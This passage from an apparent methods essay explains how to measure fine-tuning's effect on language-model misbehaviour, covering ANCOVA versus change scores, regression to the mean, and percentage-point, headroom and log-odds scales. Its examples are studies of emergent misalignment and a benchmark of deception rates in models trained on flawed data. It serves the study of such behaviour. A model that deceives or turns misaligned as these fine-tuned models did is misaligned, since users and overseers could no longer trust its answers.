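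Van Breukelen recommends two control groups and two starting measurements for non-randomised studies. Fine-tuning on a second set of harmless data can provide the second control. A second starting measurement is less informative for models than for people, because measuring people twice before treatment can show whether the groups were already diverging, while testing a starting model twice shows only how reliable the test is.

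### A noisy starting score

The measurement noise that worried Glymour and colleagues can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose that no model in either family changes, and that the families' average true rates differ by 20 points. Each measured rate is the model's true rate plus independent noise, which has the same variance before and after fine-tuning. Within each family, differences in true rates account for 60% of the variance in measured rates, which means the measured rates have a reliability of 0.6.

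The later score depends on the true rate and not on the earlier noise, so a model that measured 10 points above its family average at the start will measure only about 6 points above it next time. The slope is therefore 0.6, and ANCOVA gives

20 − 0.6 × 20 = 8 points

although nothing changed. The change scores correctly average zero in both families.

Testing each model on more prompts shrinks the false effect, because it makes each starting score more reliable. Adding more models only makes the estimate more precise, so the false 8 points become more statistically significant. Suppose the true rates within a family have a variance of 60 squared points. A test with 40 independent answers from a model whose rate is 20% adds noise with a variance of 40, which gives the reliability of 0.6. With 400 answers, the noise variance is 4, the reliability is about 0.94, and the false effect is about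 1.3 points.

Researchers who know the reliability can also correct for it by dividing the slope by the reliability within families. This gives 0.6/0.6, or 1, which turns ANCOVA into a comparison of change scores. But dividing by the reliability across all models corrects too little. If the two families have equal numbers of models, the 20-point gap between them adds 100 to the true variance, so the reliability across all models is 160/200, or 0.8. The slope is then 0.75, which leaves a false effect of 5 points.

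But the correction isn't always right. van Breukelen (2013), in *ANCOVA Versus CHANGE From Baseline in Nonrandomized Studies*, proved that correcting for noise in the starting score leads back to either ANCOVA or change scores, depending on whether the researcher assumes a true starting difference between the groups. Ordinary ANCOVA correctly handles a starting gap that arose by chance because the groups were drawn at random. When the groups really differ, as two model families usually do, it removes only part of the gap.

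Measurement noise doesn't make change scores the better choice in general. In the simulation in Tennant and colleagues' 2026 paper, sex had a true direct effect of 6.0 kg on later weight. ANCOVA estimated 7.8 kg with one noisy starting measurement, 7.0 kg with the average of two, and 6.0 kg with the true starting weight. Noise in the later weight made the estimates less precise but did not bias them. The change-score estimate was zero in every version, so ANCOVA was much closer to the direct effect even with a noisy starting weight.

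### When the two estimates bracket the truth

Researchers who can't choose between the methods can report both, and under some conditions the truth lies between them. Ding and Li (2019), in *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment*, worked out when this happens. ("Difference-in-differences" is the economists' name for a comparison of change scores, and "lagged-dependent-variable adjustment" covers ANCOVA.)

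We can predict which of the two estimates will be larger if two conditions hold, and both can be checked in the data. The later score has to rise by less than one point for each extra point at the start, and one group's starting scores have to be lower throughout the distribution, not just on average. If the treated group starts lower, the change-score estimate is at least as high as the adjusted estimate. If the treated group starts higher, the change-score estimate is no higher than the adjusted one. With family A as the treated group and family B as the comparison, the change-score estimate is 0 points and the adjusted estimate is 10.

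The change-score estimate is correct if the parallel-change assumption holds. The adjusted estimate is correct if groups with the same starting score would have had the same later scores without the treatment. The two estimates therefore bound the true effect if either assumption holds, but we can't test either one with the data.

Ding and Li applied this to Card and Krueger's well-known study of a minimum-wage rise in New Jersey, which used restaurants in neighbouring Pennsylvania as the comparison. The New Jersey restaurants started with fewer employees, an average of 17.3 against 20.3 in Pennsylvania. Using change scores, the estimated effect was 2.4 extra employees per restaurant. Adjusting for the starting number of employees reduced the estimate to 0.3 or 0.9, depending on whether the slope came from Pennsylvania alone or from both states. In another example, on how flood relief affected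 votes in Germany, the slope was almost exactly 1 and the estimates agreed to within 0.04 percentage points.

The true difference can also lie outside the range from 0 to 10 if both assumptions are false. Suppose harmless training would have widened the gap between the two model families from 20 to 26 points, because family A drifts more under any fine-tuning. The gap after flawed training is 20 points, so the flawed content affected A by 6 points less than B, a difference of −6.

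A noisy starting score is less of a problem for the bracket. Suppose the later rate depends on the true starting rate with a slope of 0.8. With perfect measurements, ANCOVA would give 20 − 0.8 × 20 = 4 points. If the starting score's reliability is 0.6, the slope falls to 0.48 and the estimate rises to 10.4. The bracket between this and the change-score estimate of zero is wider, but it still contains the correct value of 4. Both ends also have sampling error, so a cautious report would add a confidence interval to each.

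### Claims that one family is more susceptible

Which of the two Gemma models tested by Domingues and colleagues looks better depends on how much of their starting gap is subtracted. Gemma-4-31B's deception rate was 30.2 points higher than Gemma-3-12B's before training and about 7.2 points higher afterwards. If b is the share of the starting gap to subtract, the adjusted difference is 7.2 − 30.2b. Comparing levels (b = 0) makes Gemma-4-31B look worse by about 7 points, while comparing changes (b = 1) makes it look better by 23. It looks better for any b above 0.24, and by about 8 points when b is 0.5.

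These two models aren't enough to estimate the slope b, because each has only one starting rate. Estimating it would take several starting models from each family, with overlapping starting rates. Gemma-4-31B's rate also had less room to rise, which may be a separate reason it rose less.

The change scores are enough to show that, on this test, the flawed datasets raised Gemma-3-12B's deception rate more than the other model's. Showing that the Gemma 3 family is more susceptible than the Gemma 4 family requires testing more models from each. Showing that a feature of a family, such as its architecture or safety training, makes it susceptible requires testing more families, just as testing a diet requires more than two dining halls.

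Matched controls avoid much of the problem. For each model, researchers can subtract the rate after harmless training from the rate after flawed training, then compare these differences between families. This calculation doesn't use the starting rates, so there is no b to choose. In the example where harmless training takes every model to 5% plus half its starting rate, the effect is 10 points for family A and zero for family B. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, the starting alignment score predicted how far a model's score fell during insecure-code training, but not the gap between the model and its secure-code control. Ranking families by change scores could therefore have made the well-aligned ones look especially vulnerable to insecure code.

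Even with controls, family A might be more affected than family B because its models already misbehave more often, or because of something else about them. To separate these explanations, a lab could use additional safety training to bring some family-A models down to B's starting rate, and then give both families the flawed and the harmless training. If the family-A models were still more affected, their higher starting rate could not be the whole explanation. But the extra safety training might change how the models respond to flawed data, so the lab should also match the starting rates another way, such as by choosing family-A models that already start low.

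## Regression to the mean: selecting prompts and models on noisy scores

When a lab chooses family-A models that start low, some of them really do misbehave less than the rest of their family, but others scored low by luck. Suppose family A averages 30%, the lab picks models that measured 10%, and the measured rates have a reliability of 0.6. On a second test, with no training in between, the chosen models would average about 18%. If the lab fine-tuned them between the two tests, it could easily mistake that 8-point rise for an effect of fine-tuning.

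Regression to the mean is the tendency of units selected for extreme scores on a noisy measure to score closer to the average when measured again. According to *Regression to the mean* (2005), the effect is more noticeable when measurement error is large and when researchers follow up only the units they selected on their first score. It can distort any study that uses the same scores both to choose prompts, questions or models and to describe how they behaved before training.

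### How far scores move back

Suppose a prompt has a true rate T, which is the share of bad answers a model would give to it in the long run. The first measured rate is T + e₁ and the second is T + e₂, where the two errors are independent and equally variable. The scores have only T in common, so their covariance is the variance of T. Dividing this by the variance of the first score gives the slope for predicting the second score from the first:

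slope = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of e)

This slope is the reliability. The line passes through the average, so

expected second score = average + reliability × (first score − average)

Suppose a model's average rate over all prompts is 20%, the reliability is 0.6, and a developer selects prompts with an observed rate of 35%. The expected rate for these prompts on a second test is 20 + 0.6 × 15 = 29%, a fall of 6 points without any training. This is an average, and some individual prompts will score higher the second time.

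Bland (2017), in *Errors of Measurement*, illustrates the effect with the pulse rates of 185 students, each measured by two classmates. The two sets of readings averaged 72.6 and 73.3 beats per minute. Students whose first reading was between 55 and 65 averaged 66.2 on the second, although nothing had changed their heart rates in between. The effect also works backwards, with students whose second reading was in that range averaging 65 on the first.

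### Where the noise comes from

If a prompt's true rate of bad answers is 20%, the rate measured from ten answers has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10), or about 13 percentage points. About one in eight such prompts would give four or more bad answers, and about one in nine would give none. A developer who sorted prompts by these scores would put some prompts with the same true rate at opposite ends of the list.

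The table shows how more answers per prompt help. It assumes that true rates across prompts average 20% with a standard deviation of about 14 points, so ten answers per prompt give a reliability of 0.6.

| Answers per prompt | Standard error at a true rate of 20% | Reliability | Expected second score of prompts selected at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 points | 0.43 | 26% |
| 10 | 13 points | 0.60 | 29% |
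| 40 | 6 points | 0.86 | 33% |
| 100 | 4 points | 0.94 | 34% |

Training adds noise to a model's scores that collecting more answers can't remove. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained ten small models that differed only in their initial weights and ten that differed only in the order of the data. They also tested checkpoints from each run. A billion-parameter model's accuracy on one science test spanned 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between late checkpoints also tended to vary a lot between runs. A developer can therefore roughly estimate the noise between runs from a single run, though these were pretraining runs and fine-tuning may behave differently.

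Luck in training causes regression only if the developer trains the model again with a new seed. Testing the same weights again gives new answers from the same model, so any luck in its training remains. Retraining replaces that luck as well, so the scores of selected models move further back toward the mean than they would on a retest.

### Testing a fix only on prompts that failed

Suppose a developer tries 1,000 prompts once each, gets bad answers to 200 of them, and then trains a fix and tests it on those 200. This saves computing time, but a single answer is a very noisy measure of how often a prompt gets a bad answer. With the true rates assumed in the table, its reliability is only 0.13. Even if the fix did nothing, the 200 prompts would fail only about 30% of the time on a second try, so about 139 of the 200 failures would seem to have gone away.

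At the same time, about 139 of the 800 prompts that passed would now fail, so the total would still be 200 failures. The developer wouldn't see these new failures because the second test leaves those prompts out. If the fix really halved the failure rate of every prompt, the retest would give about 15%. Only the fall from 30% to 15% would be due to the fix, because the retest would have fallen from 100% to 30% without it.

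Setting the temperature (which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words) to zero reduces this noise but does not always remove it. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes tests at temperature zero with three answers per prompt. Several models had no failures on a large majority of the prompts, but failures still occurred at random. Three answers are also too few to show that a model handles a prompt reliably, because a prompt with a true failure rate of 20% will produce no failures in three answers about half the time.

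A developer who tries several fixes and keeps the best one is making another selection. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the resulting overstatement when the developer scores all the candidates on fresh prompts:

expected overstatement = (1 − reliability) × SD × κ

Here SD is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains, and κ is the expected number of standard deviations between the average gain and the highest (about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen). If the reliability is 0.6 and the SD is 5 points, the top scorer of four candidates will look about 2 points better than it is, and the top scorer of sixteen about 3.5 points better.

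### Retraining only the models that scored worst

Suppose a lab has trained 20 models with the same recipe. Their true rates average 20%, with a standard deviation of 3 points due to chance in training. The test adds a standard error of 4 points, so the measured rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. The five models with the highest measured rates would average about 26% on that test. They would average about 22% if the lab tested them again, and about 20% if it retrained them with the same recipe and new seeds.

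A lab that retrained these five with a new recipe might credit the recipe with a 6-point improvement that the old one would also have produced. Bland describes the same mistake in education. The British government reported that underperforming primary schools were improving significantly, with the largest gains among the schools that had done worst. Regression to the mean would produce that pattern without any change in teaching.

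Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied this effect on public leaderboards. Among models with the same true ability, those ranked near the top tend to have scores that are too high, and those near the bottom scores that are too low. Xu and colleagues estimated the error at each rank by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of tasks, ranking the models again, and comparing each model's sample score with its original score. Using 173 models' results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, they estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

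They checked the method by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The same reasoning applies to the worst model on a misbehaviour test. These figures don't apply there, though, because the size of the error depends on the number of prompts and how close together the models are.

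### Choosing questions that a fine-tuned model answered badly

Researchers looking for a side effect of fine-tuning may try many questions on the fine-tuned model and keep those that draw bad answers. If they use those same answers to measure how often the model answers badly, the rate will be too high. Subtracting the rate from before training doesn't correct this, because luck raised only the rate after training.

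Suppose training had no effect, so the starting model and the fine-tuned model have the same true rate on every prompt. The researchers select prompts on which the fine-tuned model scored 35%. In the earlier example, the starting model would score about 29% on those prompts, so the change score would be +6 points. A matched control would also score about 29% if its true rates were the same. (Selecting prompts on which the starting model scored 35% would produce a false fall of 6 points.)

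Betley and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment shows how much the choice of questions can matter. GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on the eight main questions but only 5.7% of the time on the preregistered ones. A critic in an online discussion objected that the team had not shared how it chose the eight. The critic also noted that a "jailbroken" GPT-4o, trained to comply with harmful requests, reached 5.2% on the preregistered questions, so the two models were hard to tell apart there.

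The controls address part of this criticism. The original GPT-4o scored 0% on the eight questions, and training on insecure code with a harmless motive did not produce the broad misbehaviour, so the questions don't elicit bad answers from every model. Betley and colleagues also found that the insecure-code model behaved differently from the jailbroken one, which was much more willing to accept harmful requests. But none of these controls can show that 20% is typical of other questions.

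The fall from 20% to 5.7% could come from noise in the first set of answers or from a real difference between the questions. Suppose the true rates in a large pool of questions average 6%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and researchers pick some questions that scored 20%. With 100 answers per question, the reliability is about 0.93, and the chosen questions would score about 19% when asked again. With ten answers per question, they would score about 14%. In both cases, most of the fall to 6% would appear only when the researchers asked different questions.

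Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap unless the team chose the questions based on very few answers. This fine-tuned model probably gives worse answers to the eight questions. That doesn't seem to be true of every model, since a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B had a rate of around 4% to 5% on both sets.

A single question can show that emergent misalignment exists if it is unrelated to the training data and the model reliably answers it badly while the controls do not. To estimate how often a model misbehaves, researchers need questions chosen without looking at its answers, so 5.7% is the better estimate.

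### Which items change between two versions of a model

A small change in an average can hide large changes in both directions. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) measured this on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, with 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. It compared Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3-8B. Each model answered each question ten times. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 points for Qwen.

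To decide whether a question had changed, Cacioli borrowed the reliable change index from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to judge whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error could explain:

index = (later score − earlier score) / standard error of the difference

The standard error combines the errors of both versions. Each version's error is the standard deviation of its scores across questions multiplied by √(1 − reliability). Cacioli estimated the reliability by repeatedly splitting the ten answers into two groups of five and comparing their scores. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement, and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. In practice, a question had to gain or lose at least two correct answers out of ten to meet either threshold.

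For Qwen, 15.3% of the 2,000 questions improved, 12.7% deteriorated and 72% did not reliably change. For Llama, the figures were 11.0%, 10.3% and 78.7%. Cacioli then excluded questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. Of the 652 left for Qwen, 46.9% improved and 39.0% deteriorated. Of those left for Llama, 33.7% improved and 28.4% deteriorated, but these percentages correspond to 591 changed questions, while those for the full test correspond to only 426. The two Qwen counts agree, so the Qwen figures are safer to use.

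Accuracy mostly rose on questions that the earlier version usually got wrong and mostly fell on those it usually got right, as regression to the mean would predict. Cacioli thinks this explains only part of the change, because regression alone should have affected the same fields in both model families. Instead, Llama got worse in physics and Qwen in law, and each improved in the other three fields.

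That argument is reasonable if the two families started with similar strengths, and the reliabilities, which were between 0.966 and 0.996, also support it. At those values, noise in the ten answers should have moved scores back by only a few percent of their distance from the average, so most of the movement must reflect real differences between the versions. But the way Cacioli left out questions exaggerates the pattern. A question that the old version always got wrong stays in the smaller set only if the new version sometimes got it right, so the score on every such question had to improve. The shares for all 2,000 questions don't have this problem.

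The study measured accuracy, so the shares may differ for misbehaviour. Still, it shows that testing a fix only on earlier failures is risky even when the scores are reliable, because the test would find the prompts that improved and miss those that got worse. Testing each question once is also a poor way to find either kind of change. For Llama, single answers at temperature zero missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes they showed were not reliable.

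### Why change is related to the starting score

Regression to the mean can mislead even when researchers keep every model. Suppose they ask whether models that start with a high rate change less, and they plot each model's change against its starting rate. The slope would be negative even if training did nothing.

If the true rate T stays the same, the measured change is e₂ − e₁, the difference between the two errors. The starting score contains e₁ and the change contains −e₁, so their covariance is minus the variance of the error. With a reliability of 0.6, the slope of the change on the starting score is −0.4, so a model that scores 10 points above average at the start will seem to fall by 4 points on average. The correlation between the starting score and the change is −√((1 − 0.6)/2), or about −0.45. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero,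 Paradis and colleagues, 2013) points out that if the two scores are unrelated but equally variable, the correlation is −1/√2, or about −0.71.

Chiolero and colleagues describe how regression to the mean misled medical researchers. In many trials of blood-pressure drugs, pressure fell more among patients who started with higher pressure, which suggested that the drugs worked better for them. The relationship disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

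Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation of −0.60 between a model's starting alignment score and its change after training on insecure code has the same problem. If starting and final scores were equally variable and correlated at 0.28, this formula would give −0.60. Their comparison with secure-code controls avoids the problem because that difference doesn't include the starting score.

The statistician Oldham proposed a remedy more than 50 years ago: compare the change with the average of the starting and final scores. The covariance is then

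½ × (variance of final scores − variance of starting scores)

If training does nothing and the test is equally noisy both times, the scores before and after training have equal variances and Oldham's correlation is zero. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* (Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues, 2022), a paper on recovery after strokes, explains that the correlation is zero only when the variances are equal.

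The method therefore also responds to anything that changes the spread. Suppose fine-tuning affects some models more than others, in a way unrelated to where they started, and the standard deviation of their rates grows from 10 to 12 points. Oldham's correlation would be about 0.3, and a reader could conclude that models with high starting rates are more vulnerable. Goldsmith and colleagues note that the method does not deal with ceilings either. Chiolero and colleagues point out that it estimates how change relates to the midpoint between the two scores, not to the starting score.

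If researchers know how noisy the test is, they can correct the slope directly. Blomqvist's method uses k, the share of the variance in starting scores that comes from measurement error:

corrected slope = (observed slope + k) / (1 − k)

In the example, k is 0.4 and the observed slope is −0.4, so the corrected slope is zero. In simulations of children's body mass index, Chiolero and colleagues found that this method gave the right answer on average when k was accurate. Researchers can estimate k fairly easily for language models because they can ask a model the same question as often as they like.

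### The starting rate as a predictor of misalignment

Chen and colleagues gave their forecasting system four pieces of information about each planned training run, including the starting model's rate of the behaviour being forecast. The system predicted whether the behaviour would "emerge", meaning rise significantly and by more than a minimum amount. A high starting rate was a weak and unstable warning sign of emergence.

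Behaviours with higher starting rates emerged more often, but within a single behaviour, the runs in which it emerged tended to have started slightly lower. Chen and colleagues call the second pattern "largely mechanical", because they measure emergence as a gain over the starting rate. They rule out a ceiling effect because the starting rates were only around 3%.

In the fitted system, the starting rate had a weight of −0.19, compared with +0.96 for how often the behaviour had emerged in other runs. The starting rate's weight was statistically significant if every result counted as independent (p = 0.003), but not after allowing for the similarity of results from the same dataset (p = 0.09).

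The starting rate alone had an AUROC of 0.410 on the test models. AUROC is the probability that a predictor scores a case where the behaviour emerged above one where it did not, so guessing gives 0.5. A predictor based on one number can do worse than guessing only if the relationship it learned from the training models is reversed in the test models. Even so, removing the starting rate from the full system lowered its AUROC slightly, from 0.797 to 0.782.

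Sampling noise may explain little of this negative relationship. Each starting rate came from 4,000 answers, so its standard error at a rate of 3% is at most about 0.3 points. If models' starting rates differ by several points, the relationship probably has another cause. For example, a dataset might bring models to similar final rates wherever they started, so those that started lower would really rise more. Chen and colleagues could check by testing each starting model twice, using one set of answers as the predictor and the other to calculate the change. Any remaining relationship could not come from a shared error.

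### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to collect fresh answers after selecting the prompts or models. Bland recommends taking two starting measurements, one for choosing the participants and the other for the analysis. In the earlier example, the developer would ask the unfixed model the selected prompts again and get about 29%. If the fixed model then scored 15%, the estimated effect would be 14 points instead of 20. This requires one more set of answers. Some prompts will fall below the original cut-off the second time, but the developer should keep them, because dropping them would be another selection.

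Fresh answers to the same prompts don't show how the fix works on other prompts. Measuring that requires new prompts, and a small number gives a noisy estimate. In Hu and Tang's experiments, language models rewrote their own instructions, and the system kept each rewrite that scored better than the current version. Testing the first and final instructions on 64 items not used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

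When a lab retrains its worst models, it needs a control group selected in the same way. Retesting the old weights isn't enough, because it doesn't account for bad luck in the original training runs. The lab could take the ten worst models, retrain five chosen at random with the new recipe, and retrain the other five with the old one. Regression to the mean should move both groups towards the average by the same amount, so the difference between them estimates the effect of the new recipe. The lab has to pay for five training runs that it doesn't expect to use, and five models per group may be too few to detect a small effect.

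Shrinkage moves each score towards the average without requiring new answers. The researcher uses the formula for the expected second score, so 35% becomes 29%. The result depends on a good estimate of the reliability and on choosing the right average. If a model comes from a family that averages 30%, its score should move towards 30%, not towards the average of all families. If every prompt has the same reliability and average, shrinkage leaves the order of the prompts unchanged, so it can't help a developer choose between them.

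Hu and Tang found that shrinkage worked well on average. With 16 items for selection, the measured advantage of the winning rewrites over the others in their group was 5 points too high. Shrinkage brought the average advantage to within 0.6 points of the held-out result. But reliability estimates from a single run were imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21.

Better measurement doesn't necessarily lead to a better model. In a preregistered study, Hu and Tang found that accuracy on held-out items was lower than the final score on the items used for selection, by 13 to 20 points when the system selected on 16 items and by 1 to 5 points when it selected on 256. They also tried a stricter rule, which chose a rewrite on half of the items and kept it only if it also did better on the other half. Over whole runs, this rule did not produce larger gains on held-out items than keeping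 whatever scored better.

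## Percentage points, ratios, headroom and log-odds

Which of two models changed more depends on the scale. In percentage points, a rise in misbehavior from 2% to 12% is the same size as a rise from 50% to 60%. As a ratio, the first rise is larger, because the first model now misbehaves six times as often as before and the second only 1.2 times as often. But the second model changed more when measured by the share of good answers lost, which is a fifth for the second model and about a tenth for the first.

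| Scale | Formula | 2% to 12% | 50% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | r₁ − r₀ | 10 | 10 |
| Ratio | r₁ / r₀ | 6 | 1.2 |
| Headroom share | (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Log-odds shift | ln[r₁/(1 − r₁)] − ln[r₀/(1 − r₀)] | 1.90 | 0.41 |

Headroom is the distance between the starting rate and 100%, so the headroom share is the proportion of the possible rise that took place. The odds are the number of bad answers for each good one. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so they are zero at a rate of 50% and have no upper or lower limit.

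### What each scale assumes about training

Each scale defines differently what it means for training to affect two models equally. If training raises one model's rate from 2% to 12% and has "the same effect" on a model that starts at 50%, the second model's final rate depends on the scale used.

| Scale on which the effects are equal | Second model ends at | How training would have to act |
|---|---|---|
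| Percentage points | 60% | It adds ten bad answers per hundred |
| Ratio | 300%, which is impossible | It multiplies an existing tendency by six |
| Headroom share | 55% | It spoils a tenth of the answers that would have been good |
| Log-odds | 87% | It pushes an underlying tendency by a fixed amount |

Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, explain the headroom share with Russian roulette. The gun kills one player in six, but it only changes the outcome for people who would otherwise have survived. If someone's risk of dying from other causes during the study is b, their risk with the game is b + (1 − b)/6. The game adds 16.7 percentage points to a risk of zero and only 1.7 to a risk of 90%, but the headroom share is one sixth for everyone.

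The log-odds scale suits a different assumption, that an S-shaped curve converts an underlying tendency into a rate. The same change in that tendency then moves the rate a lot near 50% but very little near 0% or 100%. When both rates are low, the ratio of the odds is close to the ratio of the rates (6.7 against 6 for the first model), so the log-odds and ratio scales differ mainly at higher rates.

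The headroom share was in use outside AI long ago. In 1958 the biostatistician Mindel Sheps argued that researchers should divide a harmful effect by the number of people who could still have been harmed. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, traces the same formula to a 1925 paper on insect sprays and to a psychological theory of how people judge causes. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, show that the share stays the same in groups with different starting risks, provided that the treatment never prevents the outcome in anyone and that whatever makes people susceptible to the treatment is unrelated to their starting risk.

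Both conditions are doubtful for fine-tuning. Deception fell in EMERGE's matched controls, so training can turn bad answers into good ones. Weak safety training might both give a model a high starting rate and make it easier to corrupt. A constant headroom share is therefore a hypothesis to test, as is a constant shift in log-odds.

The scales also behave differently when averaged. Suppose half the prompts in a test start at 10% and half at 80%, and training multiplies the odds by six on every prompt. The rates become 40% and 96%, so the overall rate goes from 45% to 68%, but the overall odds grow only 2.6 times. The log-odds shift is 1.79 on each prompt but 0.95 for the test as a whole. The overall change in percentage points is always the average of the changes on the prompts. Headroom shares also average correctly if each prompt is weighted by its headroom, as Colnet and colleagues show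 for the equivalent medical measure.

### How floors and ceilings create and hide differences

Suppose training adds 1.9 to the log-odds of three models that start at 2%, 50% and 98%. Their rates rise by 10, 37 and 1.7 percentage points. A researcher who compared points would conclude that the middle model was by far the most susceptible, although all three changed equally in log-odds. Comparing points can also hide a difference. The two models at the start of this section both rose by 10 points, but the first moved more than four times as far in log-odds.

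With enough training on flawed data, every model might reach 100%. The models that started lowest would then have risen the most, whether or not they were more susceptible. Studies of memory have a similar problem, with a floor instead of a ceiling. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, point out that recall approaches zero after a long enough delay, however well people learned the material. People who learned more must then lose more, which doesn't mean that they forget faster.

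### EMERGE's headroom formula

Domingues and colleagues use the headroom share because their eight behaviours start at very different rates, so some have much less room to rise than others. For anti-human sentiment, every model starts below 1%, so dividing by the headroom changes almost nothing. For deception, the starting rates run from 40.1% to 70.3%, and dividing by the headroom makes the rise 1.7 to 3.4 times as large.

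The choice of scale has a large effect on the benchmark's most prominent result. Deception has by far the largest average shift when measured by headroom share, but ranks fourth by raw change. The table of raw changes gives average rises of 23 points for anti-human sentiment, 21 each for discrimination and abusive content, and just under 21 for deception.

The same happens within a single model. Ministral-3-14B's rate of abusive content rose by 63.3 points from 1.8%, and its deception rate rose by 27.3 points from 57.8%. As shares of the available headroom, the two increases are almost identical, at 0.644 and 0.641. On the log-odds scale, abusive content rose about three times as much as deception (roughly 4.6 against 1.4).

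Some of the benchmark's findings hardly depend on the scale. Domingues and colleagues calculated how many independent patterns the shifts contain, on a measure that runs from 1 (all eight behaviours move together) to 8 (all move independently). They got 1.63 with headroom shares and 1.67 with percentage points.

The formula has weaknesses that matter more in other datasets. A rise scores at most 1, but a fall has no fixed limit, because a model that drops from r₀ to zero scores −r₀/(1 − r₀). That is −1 for a model that started at 50% and −9 for one that started at 90%. A model that fell from 90% to 80% would also score −1, which would cancel out the +1 of a model that rose from 0% to 100%.

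The share also becomes unstable as the starting rate nears 100%, and at 100% it is undefined. Suppose a model's true rate goes from 98% to 99%, a share of 0.5. If researchers measured the starting rate as 97%, they would get 0.67, and if they measured 99%, they would get zero. The starting rates in EMERGE are well below this range, since the smallest headroom for any model and behaviour is 29.7%.

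Physics teachers have used the same formula for decades, calling it "normalized gain". Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, describe the same faults and an alternative that always lies between −1 and 1. For medicine, Huitfeldt and colleagues favour a similar measure that divides a rise by the headroom and a fall by the starting rate. On this measure, a fall from 90% to 80% scores −0.11, because training fixed a ninth of the bad answers. Using it in EMERGE would leave the scores for rises unchanged.

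Dividing by headroom doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between models with different starting rates. Nissen and colleagues used results from 4,551 students to compare normalized gain with change divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and concluded that normalized gain favours groups that start with high scores. In EMERGE's deception results, the correlation between a model's starting rate and its change is −0.81 when change is measured in percentage points and −0.50 when it is measured as a share of headroom. These figures are rough because there are only eight models, but dividing by headroom seems to have weakened the relationship without removing it.

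### Eight models, several rankings

The table puts the deception results in order of the approximate rate after training.

| Model | Starting rate | Rise in points | Approximate level | Headroom share | Approximate log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 57.8% | 27.3 | 85.1% | 0.641 | 1.43 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 70.3% | 12.3 | 82.6% | 0.425 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.1% | 35.3 | 75.4% | 0.587 | 1.52 |
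| Gemma-3-4B | 40.7% | 34.5 | 75.2% | 0.583 | 1.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.4% | 17.8 | 74.2% | 0.408 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.2% | 14.1 | 71.3% | 0.334 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.0% | 23.7 | 69.7% | 0.446 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 62.3% | 0.2 | 62.5% | 0.005 | 0.01 |

Domingues and colleagues publish the starting rates, the average rises and the headroom shares. Each reconstructed level is the starting rate plus the average rise, and the log-odds shifts are calculated from those levels. Both are approximate because the rise for each dataset leaves out prompts on the subject of the training data. The published headroom shares are averages over datasets and judges, so they differ slightly from shares calculated from the other columns. For Gemma-4-31B, that calculation gives 0.414 instead of the published 0.425.

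Gemma-4-31B ranks second by level, seventh by rise in points, sixth by log-odds shift and fifth by headroom share. Its place by headroom share is uncertain, because its 95% interval (0.409 to 0.444) overlaps with those of Llama-3.3-70B above it and Qwen3-8B below it. Qwen3-32B rose by more points than Gemma-4-31B, but Gemma-4-31B used up a larger share of its headroom, and this reversal is larger than the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Each dataset had only one training run, so another seed might still change the result.

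To judge how much harm the flawed data did to Gemma-4-31B, one has to decide whether to treat a 12-point rise from 70% as a small increase or as a large share of the remaining 30 points.

### Differences that survive any rescaling

Some comparisons don't depend on the scale, but comparisons between the sizes of changes can. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered experiments that use the probability of a response to study something underlying it, such as memory. If the relationship between the two is curved, equal changes in probability can reflect unequal changes in memory, or the reverse. In an everyday example from Wagenmakers and colleagues, going 10 km/h faster on a 100 km journey saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it was 60 km/h.

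They call a difference between two groups' changes "removable" if some rescaling that keeps all the scores in the same order would make the changes equal. No such rescaling can remove the difference if one group rises and the other falls, or if both move in the same direction and the group that started lower ends higher. In the second case, one group's change covers the other's entire range and more, so it remains the larger change after any such rescaling.

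By this rule, Ministral-3-14B's deception rate rose more than Gemma-4-31B's on every scale, because it started lower and ended higher. Gemma-3-12B's rate rose more than Llama-3.3-70B's and Qwen3-32B's for the same reason. Every measure of change in the table also shows a larger rise for Gemma-3-12B than for Gemma-4-31B, but that difference is removable. To reverse it, a scale would have to give each point above about 75% more than four times the weight of each point below 75%.

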